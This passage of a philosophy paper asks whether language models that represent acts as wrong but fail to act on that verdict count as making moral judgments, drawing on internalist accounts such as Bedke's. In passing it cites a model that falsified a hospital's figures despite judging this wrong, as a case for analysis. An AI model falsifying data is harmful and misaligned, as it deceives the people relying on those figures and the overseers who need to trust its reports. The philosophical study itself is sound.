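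This is evidence against the view that moral knowledge brings good conduct in any sufficiently capable system. It also makes it easier to believe, as Smith and the Humeans do, that representing an act as wrong and being disposed to avoid it are distinct states. But simple internalism is a claim about moral *judgment*, and showing that one of these states can exist without the other does not show that a judgment consists of only one of them. If a moral judgment consists partly of an attitude against the act, as noncognitivists think, then a model that represents the act as wrong but lacks that attitude has only part of what a judgment requires.

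Internalists can therefore deny that OLMo-3 makes judgments, as Dung expects them to do with an unmoved superintelligence. But crediting the model with a judgment only when it acts well would be unconvincing. Kumar's complaint about the debate over psychopaths would apply here, because internalists would be choosing evidence to fit their theory. They need a reason for the denial that doesn't depend on what the model does next.

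Bedke's account counts a state of mind as a moral judgment only if its history has given it the purpose of motivating. A language model's moral representations have a different history from ours. Pretraining preserved them because they helped to predict text, and much of post-training preserves whatever produces answers that people approve of. They may therefore lack the purpose of moving the model to act, in which case Bedke's account does not count them as moral judgments. The same would be true of Ai2's model, which showed no gap between verdict and action, so an internalist who uses this argument would not be excluding only the models that ignore their verdicts.

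Some internalists might not exclude the models. Communal internalists might count a model that learned its moral vocabulary from us as a member of our community, and so accept that it makes moral judgments even when they don't move it. Bedke's verdict could also change. If developers began to reward models in training for acting on their own moral conclusions, and the representations behind those conclusions survived because they led to the rewarded conduct, then motivating the model would become part of those representations' function. A model that falsified the hospital's figures after such training would still be making a moral judgment, but the judgment would have failed to perform its function.
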